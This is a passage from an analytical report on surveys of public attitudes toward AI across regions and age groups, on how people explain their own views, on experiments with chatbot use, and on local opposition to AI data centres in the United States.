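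This explanation fails in other places. Japan's economy had grown slowly for decades, but 62% of Japanese people in 2021 expected AI to mostly help and 13% expected harm. Rwanda and Ethiopia were among the five countries where the largest shares of people felt safer in 2019, yet they are in Eastern Africa, the region where people worried most about AI two years later. The pandemic may have changed their outlook. The link Ipsos found could also run in the other direction, if people are optimistic about the economy partly because they expect AI to help it.

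Lloyd's Register Foundation suggested that people are more hopeful in countries whose companies develop AI, because those countries stand to gain from it, while countries that only buy the technology mostly face disruption. South Korea, Japan, China and Germany fit this pattern, but the United States, which leads the field, does not. Iceland and Estonia do not fit either, since they were among the ten most hopeful countries in 2021 without being AI powers. Still, hope has lasted in some rich countries. South Korea, Japan, Sweden and Germany were all in the 2021 top ten, and all had below-average concern in Pew's survey four years later.

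The foundation also pointed to exposure to digital technology, measured by internet access, but this explains little of the gap between regions. In 2021, 73% of people in Eastern Asia and 29% in Eastern Africa had been online in the past month, a difference of 44 points. Worldwide, hope was 16 points higher among people with access than among those without. At that rate, the difference in access would account for about seven points of the 35-point gap in hope between the two regions.

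Religion explains slightly better why Americans were less hopeful than East Asians. In 2021, 58% of Americans said religion was important in their daily lives, compared with 17% in Eastern Asia, and religious Americans were 18 points less likely than other Americans to expect AI to help. Together these figures account for about seven of the 25 points between Americans and East Asians. Schooling does not seem to fully explain the difference between religious people and others. Worldwide, among people with internet access and education beyond secondary school, 47% of the religious and 64% of the others expected AI to help. However, nobody has shown that belief itself causes the difference, and religious people differ from others in many ways the poll did not measure.

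Trust in government is a more promising explanation for recent differences. Across Pew's 25 countries, the share of people who are more concerned than excited about AI tends to be lower where more people trust their own country to regulate it (the correlation is about −0.5). Greece, Italy, Brazil and the United States combine low trust with high concern, while India and Israel combine high trust with low concern. But Australians and Canadians are among the most concerned despite trusting their countries more than most, and in Japan both trust and concern are low. A correlation between 25 national averages also cannot show whether trust reduces worry; that would take evidence about individuals.

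### Asia, Africa and Latin America

East Asia is the one region where every survey gives much the same result. The share of people there who expected AI to do harm was 11% in 2019 and 13% in 2021. In 2025, South Korea had the lowest concern of Pew's 25 countries, and Ipsos found that China had one of the highest levels of excitement. But few people in the region are simply enthusiastic. In Pew's survey, 61% of South Koreans and 55% of Japanese were equally concerned and excited, the two highest figures of any country in the survey. China's population is also so large that it largely determines the regional averages, which are therefore a weaker guide to opinion in neighbouring countries.

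Southeast Asians look most hopeful in online surveys. More than 80% of people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore told Ipsos in 2025 that AI would profoundly change their lives in the next three to five years, and more of them were excited than nervous. In Singapore, 81% trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, as did 76% in Indonesia. The region was more cautious when Gallup surveyed it in 2021. A third of people expected AI to help, 27% expected it to do harm, and most of the others had no opinion.

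South Asians were split almost equally between hope and worry about AI in 2019, and leaned slightly towards worry in 2021. India, the region's largest country, had the second-lowest concern in Pew's survey, but a large share of people there gave no answer. Ipsos found that nervousness in India rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, more than in any other country it surveyed, while excitement rose by two points. These results are compatible if worry is growing among Indians who use AI, while many others have yet to hear of it. Indians also have exceptionally high trust in their government to regulate AI, with 71% saying they trust it a lot.

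Views of AI vary across Africa in ways a single average hides. In 2021 the share expecting harm was 51% in Eastern Africa but 37% in Central and Western Africa, where 30% expected help. People in all three African countries Pew surveyed were less concerned than people in the United States, and Nigerians were the least concerned. Trust seems an odd explanation for Nigeria, where only 46% trusted their own country to regulate AI, but 79% trusted the United States and 79% trusted China. Polls that ask only about national governments would miss this trust in foreign regulators.

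Surveys still contradict each other most about Latin America. It was the most worried region in the 2019 World Risk Poll, where only 11% of its people associated the word "risk" with opportunity more than danger, the lowest figure in the world. In Pew's survey, Brazil was as concerned as Australia, and Argentina as concerned as the United Kingdom. Yet Ipsos lists Latin America and Asia as the places where people are most excited. The samples probably explain some of this, since Pew interviewed Brazilians, Argentines and Mexicans face to face, and the questions must explain some too. In Mexico, 47% told Pew that they were equally concerned and excited, and a poll that asks about each feeling separately can count those people in both totals.

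## Asking people where their views come from

Comparing countries can't show how individual Kenyans or Brazilians formed their views on AI. Researchers can ask them, and their answers are good evidence of what they have heard and what bothers them, but much weaker evidence of what caused their opinions.

### Lists, open questions, interviews and groups

The cheapest method is to have people choose from a list of sources. *Self-reported artificial intelligence use, knowledge, and perceptions among undergraduate medical students* reports such answers from 278 medical students in Peru: 39% named social media as their source of information about AI, 29% friends or family, 20% university readings and 7% newspapers or journals. These answers are easy to count, but they depend on the list. The paper's percentages add up to 100, so each student apparently chose one source, and the published answers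 don't include television, films or personal use of AI. A student who had learned about AI mainly by trying ChatGPT would have had to tick something else.

People answer an open question in their own words, and researchers then sort the answers into categories. Sorting takes judgement, and people who find writing hard may write very little.

Long interviews, like the 48 that Gallup held, work with people who don't read, and the researcher can ask when someone first heard of AI. In a focus group, several people discuss the subject together, so researchers can hear how they argue and which claims nobody challenges. One talkative member can sway the others, so a group of eight doesn't give eight independent answers.

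### Why people misjudge the causes of their opinions

Psychologists have a long-standing objection to all these methods. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. On their account, someone who has to explain an opinion works out a plausible cause, much as an onlooker might, and reports that.

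In one experiment they reviewed, from 1970, Bem and McConnell had people write essays against their own views. Those who believed they had chosen to do so moved towards the position in the essay. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion, while people in the control group remembered their old views accurately. Similarly, a woman who became much more worried about AI after a month of alarming headlines might sincerely say that she had always felt that way. Asking people whether their view of AI has changed is therefore a poor substitute for a panel study.

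Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report the cause of a response accurately when that cause is easy to notice and is one that people would find plausible. By that rule, a translator who says she fears AI because it took her clients is probably right. A man whose poll answer shifted because of the previous question is unlikely to know it.

The influence of films is harder to judge. One participant in *The Acceptability of AI-Driven Resource Signposting to Young People*, an interview study about a mental health app, had mixed feelings about AI "probably because I saw the Mission Impossible movie". The film is memorable and a plausible cause, so the participant might have named it whether or not it had shaped their views, as might the Minnesota truck driver who brought up *Terminator*.

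Much of Nisbett and Wilson's evidence came from laboratory studies, some involving electric shocks or fake heartbeats, which are very different from forming an opinion over years. Johansson, Hall and colleagues wrote in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006) that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited work in the recent history of consciousness studies, but that no research programme was continuing it.

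The objection mostly doesn't apply to two kinds of question. People can answer "Where have you heard about AI?" from memory and "Why do you think the risks are high?" with an argument, without knowing what caused their opinion. The answers can also rule out explanations. For example, someone who has never heard of AI cannot have formed her view from news about it.

### South Africa

The best exposure question outside the West comes from South Africa, where the Human Sciences Research Council (HSRC), a public research body, has surveyed social attitudes every year since 2003. *Beyond the hype* (Junck, Maliti and colleagues, 2025) uses the 2024/25 round, which included AI questions added by a think tank, the Global Center on AI Governance. The sample was nationally representative, with 3,095 interviews of people aged 16 and over, according to the think tank's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026).

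The Conversation's *One in three South Africans have never heard of AI* (2025), an interview with two of the researchers, gives the main results. Fieldworkers interviewed people in rural and urban areas of all nine provinces, in the official language each person preferred, which makes the sample far better than those of most surveys in Africa. Of the respondents, 37% had never heard of AI and 36% had heard of it but knew very little. The other 27% knew more, which is close to the 30% of South Africans who told Pew in 2025 that they had heard a lot about AI.

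Most information about AI came through social media. Only 4% had learned about it through formal education and 2% through their workplace or professional training. But the answer "social media" doesn't show whose views people saw there. Someone on Facebook may see a newspaper's report, a minister's speech, an expert's post, a cousin's warning or an advertisement for a scam.

Nearly 47% thought AI's impact on society was largely positive, and 40% had no clear leaning. The Conversation doesn't say whether these percentages cover everyone or only those who had heard of AI. If they cover everyone, about 60% took a side, nearly as many as had heard of AI (63%). Either almost everyone who had heard of AI had a view, or some people judged a technology they had never heard of, as many Kenyans did in Pew's survey. If the percentages cover only people who had heard of AI, about 30% of all adults thought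 its impact was largely positive.

The Conversation gives only national figures, with no breakdown for rural people, language groups or income groups. The sample is large enough for a rough comparison of rural and urban people. About a third of South Africans live in rural areas, so if the sample matched the population it would include around 1,000 of them, with a margin of error of about three points before any design effect. The nearest available breakdown is from a 2022 HSRC survey about science and technology in general. HSRC's *Across the divide* reports that urban residents were the most positive and rural residents somewhat more reserved.

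An online poll by Google and Ipsos gives a very different picture, with 70% of South African adults saying they had used an AI chatbot, iAfrica reports. If both surveys described all adults, at least 43% would have used a chatbot while knowing little or nothing about AI. The simplest explanation is that online polls miss people who are offline, though some people surely use AI without knowing its name, and chatbots spread fast between the surveys.

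### News and friends in seven African countries

*Africans are increasingly online* (2026) draws on telephone interviews by Afrobarometer, an African polling network, with adults in Angola, Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal and Tanzania. Among those who use the internet, 82% get news from social media at least a few times a week, and 51% get it that often from other websites.

These figures support the South African finding only loosely. Afrobarometer didn't ask about AI, South Africa was not among the seven countries, and people who are already online will naturally get more of their news online. A separate question, on where people learn about tools for staying safe online, is more informative. Friends and family came first at 62%, followed by social media (60%), online videos (48%), news articles or websites (32%) and the workplace (29%). People could evidently give several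 answers, which helps explain why the workplace figure is so much higher than the 2% in South Africa.

Friends and family also came second among the Peruvian students. If people learn about AI in the same way, they get much of their information through conversation, and a researcher who measures only their news habits will miss it.

### The reasons Americans give

Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports on a June 2025 survey of 5,023 US adults, 57% of whom rated AI's risks to society as high or very high. Those respondents then gave their main reason in their own words. The largest group, 27%, wrote about the erosion of human abilities and connections, such as people becoming lazy or less able to think for themselves. Another 18% worried about the accuracy of information, 17% wrote about control of AI, and 11% about its use for crime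 and other bad purposes. A further 9% cited job loss, according to the host of a podcast interview that Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, gave to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

These percentages exclude the 43% of adults who did not rate the risks as high. The 27% who fear the erosion of abilities are therefore about 15% of all adults, and the 9% who mention jobs are about 5%.

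The category "control" is also broader than it sounds. To illustrate it, Pew Research Center quotes a man who thinks society "will be too slow to regulate and control AI", which is a complaint about governments. Others had rogue machines in mind, since Yam said a notable share of all the open answers mentioned *Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The 17% therefore includes both fear of losing control of AI and frustration with weak rules. Yam thinks the films have primed people to see AI as sinister, as no film did for the smartphone, though answers like these can't confirm that the films had this effect.

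Other researchers have asked Americans open questions and found a different order. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) counts the fears of 330 people who matched the US population by age, sex, ethnicity and political views. Job loss was the most common fear by a wide margin.

| Theme | Pew Research Center: main reason, among those who rate risks high | The same, as a share of all adults | *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*: mentions by 330 people |
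|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker human abilities and connections | 27% | 15% | 73 |
| False or unreliable information | 18% | 10% | 55 |
| Control of AI | 17% | 10% | 49 |
| Irresponsible or criminal use | 11% | 6% | 66 |
| Job losses | 9% | 5% | 144 |

The 73 in the first row is the sum of three of the study's themes: less inventive thinking, overreliance on AI and weaker social ties. The categories don't match exactly, but no reasonable regrouping would close the gap on jobs. The most likely cause is that the two surveys asked different questions. Pew asked for the main reason that AI is risky for society, while the other study asked for fears and let people give more than one. Someone who expects to lose her job to AI might well name that as a fear but give a different main reason why AI is risky for society.

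*Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026), by the polling consultancy Slingshot Strategies, gives a third ranking of worries. In March and April 2026, 1,087 adults spoke their answers into a microphone, and the most common worries were lack of regulation, job loss and the erosion of truth. The firm sells this method and its summary gives almost no percentages, so the ranking is less useful than the answers themselves. Several people said they distrusted AI companies for putting profit first. When people talked about jobs, they talked about their own work and households. An open question removes the pollster's list of options, but its wording still affects the answers, and there are at least three defensible rankings of what Americans fear most about AI.

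Pew identifies the people it quotes only by sex and age, so the quotations can't show whether rural or poorer Americans give different reasons. One woman in her sixties did mention rural areas, but she was hopeful because she thought AI could speed up diagnosis where patients depend on whichever doctor is available.

### Farmers, villagers and people without homes

Studies of rural and poor people are usually small, and the way researchers found their participants matters more than the number.

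In Australia, researchers held 12 discussion groups with 67 people about AI and robots in farming. *You're opening Pandora's Box* reports that participants worried about the future of farm work, rural identity, the power of large companies, and animal welfare. Many also expected the machines to arrive whatever people thought of them. *A Step Too Far?*, from the same project, reports that although a recruitment firm chose people by gender, age, occupation, postcode and education, most participants in the discussion groups had no connection to agriculture and just over half had a degree. The team also held two community juries, in which ordinary people deliberate before reaching a view. All 11 jurors in Mildura had lived or worked in a community that relies on farming, compared with two in Melbourne, so the Mildura jury is the better guide to farming regions.

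In Ghana, 36 smallholder farmers answered a questionnaire about Pezego, a system in which a language model drafts farming advice and an agricultural adviser, called an extension officer, checks it. *Pezego-HITL* (2026) reports that the farmers strongly agreed that knowing an officer had checked the advice increased their trust in it. It concludes that the findings "prove" that fully automated advice lacks the credibility of advice that a person has verified. The questionnaire can't prove that, because it relies on farmers' reports of what caused their own trust, the kind of report Nisbett and Wilson warned about. The claim is plausible, since an officer's approval is easy to notice. Researchers could test it by giving some farmers the same advice without the officer's name.

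A village sample can also underrepresent women. *Generative AI-Driven Decision-Making for Disease Control and Pandemic Preparedness Model 4.0* (2025) surveyed 264 people in rural Bangladesh, and 229 of them were men. Respondents' occupations varied, from farmers and labourers to rickshaw pullers and beekeepers, but 31 respondents were housewives, so at most four women had any other occupation. The study can show what village men think of AI in health care, but it provides little evidence about village women.

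*The Impact of Large Language Models on K-12 Education in Rural India* (2025) relies on secondhand accounts of villagers' views, drawn from 23 interviews with student volunteers who teach in rural schools. The volunteers expected some villagers to welcome AI and others to see it as a distraction. One said that parents would see it as a route to "a brighter future for their children". By contrast, an American schoolteacher who answered Pew's question feared that AI was taking curiosity and problem-solving away from children. But the Indian parents didn't speak for themselves, and a volunteer who likes AI may overestimate how many parents share that feeling.

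People on the lowest incomes rarely appear in this research. *Co-Design of a Health Screening Program Fact Sheet by People Experiencing Homelessness* reports on focus groups with 23 people, 17 of whom had heard of AI. The 16 who rated their knowledge averaged 2.38 on a scale from 1 (not familiar at all) to 5. Participants accepted AI as an aid in health care, but one said it would be "frightening" if AI made decisions without human oversight.

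Language requirements exclude more people than any other single rule. *Nteasee* (2024) surveyed people in South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana and Rwanda about AI in health, but the questionnaire ended for anyone who said they struggled to read English. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) offered its survey only in English and reports that it couldn't reach rural communities with limited access to technology. Most of its respondents were European millennials, and 30% of the public sample worked in technology. It found no significant difference between the technology workers and everyone else, but this cannot show that people in those rural communities would have given similar answers.

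### What closed polls leave out

People name several concerns that the usual poll questions about jobs, danger and excitement miss. The Conversation's interviewees said that people in South Africa worry less about technology taking over than about how to use it or get access to it. The Ghanaian farmers complained mainly about poor mobile coverage, and they asked for a voice service and for local languages such as Twi. If a question offers only "concerned" or "excited" as answers, people can't say that they worry about missing out on AI.

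Concerns about dignity are also hard to find in polls. South Africans told the fieldworkers that they feared machines would replace or devalue them, and being devalued is a different harm from losing a wage. HSRC's *Bridging innovation and inequality* argues for AI policies that protect human dignity and *ubuntu*, a southern African ethic that ties each person's humanity to that of others. The Australians who talked about rural identity had a similar loss in mind, which compensation for lost work would not cover.

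Resignation can distort polls without anyone noticing. A person who thinks AI is unstoppable may tell a pollster that she is only somewhat concerned, because worrying seems pointless. A few of Slingshot's respondents said that job losses had gone too far to stop. Yam made the related point to Wiblin, the podcast's host, that people chose to use the internet and smartphones but often can't tell when they are dealing with AI. The 2026 Nebraska survey made a rare attempt to measure this by asking people about control over AI in their own lives.

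Open-ended questions also miss some concerns, most clearly religious ones. None of the five common reasons people gave in Pew's open answers involved religion. Yet when Pew asked directly, 73% of Americans said AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God, more than the 60% who objected to AI helping to govern the country. Few people would think to list faith advice as a risk of AI, so researchers who want to know about it have to ask.

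## Testing whether direct experience changes concern

People can't reliably tell what caused their own opinions, so researchers test whether experience matters by comparing people who have had an experience with people who haven't. They can do this for two kinds of experience with AI, using it and living near data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Companies now plan to build these mostly in the American countryside. Losing work to AI would be a third kind, but pollsters mostly ask workers whether they fear it, not whether it has happened.

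### Users and non-users

The most detailed figures on use come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring and summer 2026 surveys, which grouped people by how often they had used AI in the past month. Heavy users had used it many times or almost every day, light users a few times at most, and non-users never. In the summer survey, 54% of non-users expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users.

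These shares are not adjusted for differences between people who use AI and people who don't. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that the gap holds after accounting for party, age, gender, education, income, race and religion. People who use AI more also tend to have heard more about it. Among heavy users, 91% had heard at least a moderate amount, against 53% of non-users. When the researchers held use and hearing about AI constant in turn, only use predicted a less negative outlook, so hearing a lot about AI without using it apparently doesn't make people more hopeful.

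The pattern was weaker in the spring, when 46% of non-users, 47% of light users and 34% of heavy users were negative. Non-users seem no more negative than light users in these figures, but 23% of them were unsure. Among people who gave a view, 60% of non-users, 51% of light users and 36% of heavy users were negative in spring, compared with 64%, 43% and 31% in summer. The order was the same both times, but the gap between non-users and heavy users was wider in summer.

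Using AI makes much less difference to concern about specific harms. The table shows the share of each group in the summer survey who expected a negative effect over ten years. The last row instead shows the share who opposed new data centres in their own area.

| Subject | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country as a whole | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
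| Children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| Accuracy of news and information | 57% | 50% | 49% |
| Environment | 54% | 47% | 46% |
| Jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| New data centres nearby | 64% | 60% | 60% |

Heavy users were 25 points less negative than non-users about AI's effect on the country, but only one point less negative about jobs and no less negative about privacy. Even if using AI reassures people about some of its effects, they may still expect it to take people's jobs and expose their data.

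Workers' fears for their own jobs also vary little with use. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 41% of employed people were worried in the spring that AI would cost them their job or some of their hours. The spring tables imply shares of 46% among non-users who were working, 39% among light users and 42% among heavy users. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found that American workers put the chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20% on average, whether or not they used it at work.

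### Do optimists try AI, or does AI make optimists?

The gap in outlook could exist even if using AI changed no one's mind, because people who expect good things from AI are more likely to try it. Adjusting for age or party doesn't remove that difference in attitude.

Some people avoid chatbots because of their concerns. In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked the half of American adults who don't use chatbots why not. Six in ten said lack of interest was a major reason, and worries about privacy and accuracy came next. Fewer than a third said that not knowing how to use them was a major reason. About seven in ten thought they were unlikely to start within a year.

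Annenberg's two surveys contain a hint of the same sorting. Reported use fell between them, as the share who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21% and the share who used it almost every day fell from 22% to 16%. Over the same months, the negative share rose by eight points among non-users and fell by seven among light users and five among heavy users, although the national figure fell by only about two. A woman who tried a chatbot in February, disliked it and gave it up would have moved from the light users to the non-users by July. Her move would make the light users look more hopeful and the non-users gloomier, even though her opinion hadn't changed.

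The gap widened from 12 points to 25, but the surveys included only 195 non-users in the spring and 253 in the summer. If the two surveys were separate samples, the margin of error on that change would be about 14 points, so chance could explain it.

But most people answered both surveys, so a direct test is possible. Among people who weren't using AI in the spring, a researcher could check whether those who started by the summer became more hopeful than those who didn't. She could also check whether people who were pessimistic in the spring were more likely to stop using AI by the summer. Annenberg's published analysis of the matched answers covers other questions, such as how stable each view was and how far opinion shifted on average.

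Its panel is probably too small for the most direct version of this test anyway. If a quarter of the people who were non-users in the spring had started by the summer, that group would have about 50 people, and estimates for it would have a margin of error near 18 points. A larger panel would help. *Gaps in large language model awareness, usage, and perceptions* (Angrisani, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a probability-based panel of 12,224 US residents twice over a year about their awareness, use and opinions of the models behind chatbots.

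One relevant result, on AI in health care, comes from surveying the same people over time. *ChatGPT Use Reduces Uncertainty on Healthcare AI* summarises a study by Isaksen, Schaarup and colleagues, in which people who had tried ChatGPT or used it often were more likely to move from having no view to seeing benefits. They were also less likely to become uncertain if they already had a view. Scepticism nevertheless grew overall. This fits the idea that experience helps people make up their minds, but the participants had chosen whether to try ChatGPT. If someone warmed to AI and started using a chatbot between two yearly surveys, the data would not show which came first.

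### Experiments that assign people to use AI

An experiment avoids this problem because the researcher decides who uses the AI. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports one run in Britain in July 2023 with 1,041 working-age adults recruited by YouGov. Everyone did three short tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging which of two opposing texts was more persuasive, and answering questions about a difficult passage. The researchers encouraged 504 of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. Afterwards, both groups answered the same questions.

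The researchers had predicted that using ChatGPT would make people more afraid for their jobs and more negative about AI. Instead, the ChatGPT group was 5 to 8 points more likely to think that AI would benefit people like them and that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. It was also 7 to 10 points less likely to agree that AI poses a serious threat to humanity or that the government should limit some uses. Fear of losing one's job to a machine did not change.

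Half an hour of office tasks gives people some evidence about whether a chatbot could do their job, but almost none about whether AI threatens humanity. If they had learned only from that experience, their answers about jobs should have changed rather than their answers about humanity, but the reverse happened. The most likely explanation is that a pleasant experience improved people's general impression of AI, and that many had no firm view of the threat to humanity to begin with.

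One result is particularly relevant to people outside the technology hubs. Among people without a university degree, 14% of those who used ChatGPT thought they were likely to lose their job to someone with better technological skills, compared with 6% of those who didn't use it. Among graduates, the figures were 8% for users and 11% for non-users. This is one of many comparisons the researchers made, so it needs to be replicated. Still, it is plausible that using ChatGPT reassures graduates but makes people with less schooling worry about competing with others who use it.

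The participants were also not typical, since all of them already had ChatGPT accounts at a time when most people didn't, and men were overrepresented. Haslberger and colleagues argue that this makes their estimates conservative, because a complete novice would be more impressed. That may be true of curious novices, but it is harder to believe of the Americans who told Pew they weren't interested. Participants answered the questions minutes after the tasks, so the study can't show whether the change lasted.

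Two smaller studies reached different conclusions about how far a good impression of a chatbot extends to AI in general. In *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues (2025) had some of 220 participants talk briefly to a chatbot in April 2023. The conversation reduced their fear of that chatbot and of AI in familiar, concrete settings such as medicine, but not in more abstract or speculative ones. It also made them no more hopeful about what AI could do for society. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as Haslberger's. In *Use matters*, Flaßhoff, Anicker and Marcinkowski (2025) held three 20-minute laboratory sessions with ChatGPT and found that using it increased acceptance of AI, especially when participants explored it with some guidance and without a practical task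 to finish.

All three studies gave people a helpful chatbot. Many people on low incomes are more likely to encounter AI as a system that makes decisions about them. In another experiment in 2023, researchers hired American online workers and told some that an algorithm had assigned their task and others that a member of staff had. Some got the better-paid task they wanted and others didn't. Workers who were told an algorithm had decided were less satisfied and put in less effort. But several days later they were no more or less willing than the others to let algorithms make public policy decisions, such as who receives food stamps, even if the algorithm had denied them the better-paid task. The sum at stake was two dollars, so a family that loses its benefits because of a faulty program might react differently.

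### Why the young use AI and dislike it

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on its yearly survey with Bentley University, reports that 47% of people aged 18 to 29 think AI does more harm than good, compared with 39% of all adults. The share among young adults was 27% in 2024 and 36% in 2025. If using AI made people more hopeful, young adults should be the most hopeful group, assuming they use AI the most. Pew reports both AI use and opinion by age.

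| Age | Use chatbots, February 2026 | Expect harm to society, February 2026 | Not sure, February 2026 | More concerned than excited, 2021 | More concerned than excited, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 48% | 8% | 31% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 39% | 12% | 34% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 38% | 12% | 41% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 35% | 21% | 43% | 59% |

Young people are the most negative about AI's effect on society, by 13 points over the oldest group. Part of that gap comes from older people saying they aren't sure, and it shrinks to about 8 points when those people are left out. However, people over 65 are the most concerned about AI in daily life.

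The youngest adults are not always the most frequent AI users. In Annenberg's summer survey, 37% of people under 30 were heavy users, compared with 46% of those aged 30 to 49. Still, young adults use AI far more than the oldest adults do, and they expect more harm from it.

Both patterns can hold if young people are more pessimistic to begin with. Suppose that 40% of young users and 60% of young non-users expect harm, while among older people the figures are 20% and 40%. In both age groups, the share expecting harm is 20 points lower among users. If two-thirds of the young and a quarter of the old use AI, then about 47% of the young and 35% of the old expect harm, which is very close to what Pew found. Annenberg's adjusted result is consistent with this, since the gap between users and non-users remained after accounting for age.

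Expected job losses may help explain why young people start out gloomier. Pew Research Center found that 73% of under-30s expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over 20 years, up from 61% in 2024, and in the Bentley survey the share expecting job losses over ten years rose from 62% to 75% in a single year. But jobs can't be the whole explanation, because in Annenberg's spring survey only about a third of working under-30s were worried about their own job or hours, compared with nearly half of workers aged 30 to 49.

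Direct experience with AI may itself add to concern if some of that experience is bad. For example, a student who relies on a chatbot for essays may feel her writing getting worse. Pew Research Center found that 25% of adults under 30 thought chatbots helped their creativity and 20% thought they hurt it, a nearly even split that doesn't appear among older people.

Concern among 18-to-29-year-olds could also change because the group's members change. Anyone who was 25 or older in 2021 had left the group by 2026, so turnover could matter a good deal over five years. But only about a twelfth of the group turns over in a year, so turnover could explain all of the latest rise, from 47% concerned in 2025 to 55% in 2026, only if every newcomer were concerned and nobody who left had been. Most of that increase probably comes from people changing their answers, or from chance.

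### Rising use and souring views

The same reasoning applies to the whole country. Pew Research Center reports that chatbot use rose from 33% of American adults in 2024 to 49% in 2026. The 2024 survey asked only people who had heard of chatbots whether they had "ever used" one, while the 2026 survey asked everyone whether they "ever use" one. The growth is too large for the new wording to explain all of it. The share of adults who are more concerned than excited about AI has barely moved since 2023, and the share expecting fewer jobs has risen from 64% to 71%.

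If using AI calms people, its growing use should have lowered concern only slightly. In Annenberg's summer survey, about 35% of all users were negative about AI, 19 points lower than among non-users. Even if using AI caused the whole gap, a 16-point increase in the share of people who use it would lower the national figure by 0.16 × 19, or about three points. A modest rise in worry among both users and non-users would hide that drop, and Gallup's Bentley survey found a rise of eight points in a year.

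Something similar seems to have happened in Switzerland. Researchers there surveyed about 1,500 people before the launch of ChatGPT and about as many afterwards, and asked how acceptable it was for AI to take part in various decisions. The share answering "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%.

The calculation also limits how much use could explain the gaps in concern between groups in this report. Pew found that 41% of lower-income Americans use chatbots and 40% expect AI to harm society, compared with 66% and 33% of upper-income Americans. On the same generous assumption, the 25-point difference in use would account for nearly five of the seven points between the groups' expectations of harm. Microsoft's estimates of use differ by about 17 points between rural and metropolitan counties, which would make rural people about three points more negative, too small a difference for an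 ordinary poll to detect.

### Living near a data centre

Until recently, the AI industry rarely built near rural Americans. Radde and a colleague at Pew counted more than 3,000 operating data centres in the United States in February 2026, 87% of them in urban areas. Of the more than 1,500 that companies were planning or building, 67% were in rural areas, and 39% were in counties that had no data centres. The analysis uses the Census Bureau's definition of rural, which can include farmland on the edge of a city.

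Living near a data centre seems to make little difference to people's opinions. About 38% of Americans live within five miles of an operating data centre and another 4% within five miles of a planned one. These people had much the same views as everyone else about how data centres affect the environment, energy costs and local jobs. But nearly all existing centres are urban, so this mostly compares city residents with other people, and many of those living nearby may never have noticed the building. A farmer who watches several hundred acres of fields become a construction site has a different experience, and a national sample includes too few such people for their views to show up in the results.

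A poll by the advocacy group Climate Power separated out rural voters in counties where a data centre project was contested (*GSG Data Center Survey Memo*, 2026). Of these voters, 34% had a favourable view of data centres and 46% an unfavourable one, compared with 39% and 35% of voters nationwide. Some of that difference may come from living in a rural area rather than from the dispute. The poll doesn't conflict with Pew's finding. A data centre may have to provoke a dispute before it changes many minds, and most of the data centres near Pew's 38% evidently hadn't done so.

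Rural people differ most from others in their worry about electricity costs. *Rural Americans are Concerned About the Impact of Data Centers* (White, Low and colleagues, 2026) describes the Gardner Food and Agricultural Policy Survey, in which a University of Illinois team asked about 1,000 adults in February 2026 how worried they were about several effects of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. On electricity costs, 57.9% of rural respondents chose 6 or 7, compared with 49.7% in the suburbs and 46.9% in cities. City residents were the most likely to be very worried about water, at 44.5%, but the average level of worry about it didn't differ significantly between places. The sample came from an opt-in panel and contained too many graduates. If rural people made up a fifth of it, the 11-point gap between rural and city respondents on electricity would be only just larger than chance could produce.

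Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found in March 2026 that 71% of Americans opposed a data centre in their area. Opposition did not differ meaningfully by how urban the respondent's area was, or by age or income. In the same survey, 53% opposed a nuclear power plant in their area.

### Local opposition since 2025

Opposition to local data centres has grown faster than almost any other opinion connected with AI. Gizmodo's *Americans Have Grown Dramatically Anti-Data Center in Just Months, Survey Finds* reports that the first poll by the news site Heatmap found 43% in favour of a project near their homes and 42% against. Nine months later, 71% were against. By mid-August 2026, opposition had reached 75% of 2,045 registered voters, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026). The polling firm Change Research (2026) found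 a similar shift. In March 2025, 51% of voters supported data centres in their local area and 26% opposed them, but by April 2026 about 25% supported them and 65% opposed them.

Annenberg found 49% opposed in the spring of 2026 and 61% in the summer. Its spring figure is far lower than Gallup's 71% from the same month, but Annenberg let people answer "neither", and 30% did. Among those who took a side, 70% were opposed in the spring, almost the same as Gallup's figure, and 81% in the summer.

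Most of Annenberg's respondents answered both surveys, so its figures also show that individuals changed their minds. Among the 1,241 people who took both, opposition rose by an average of 12.5 points (95% confidence interval 9 to 16). The change was largest among people aged 65 and over, whose opposition rose from 41% to 57% while their support fell from 33% to 17%.

People who have heard more about data centres seem to be more hostile to them. Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas* (2026) reports that 67% of people who had heard a lot about data centres thought they were mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. But in January a quarter of Americans had heard nothing about data centres, and more adults thought they were good for local jobs than bad (25% to 15%). Many people who had no opinion then may have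 formed one since.

### From the data centre to AI itself

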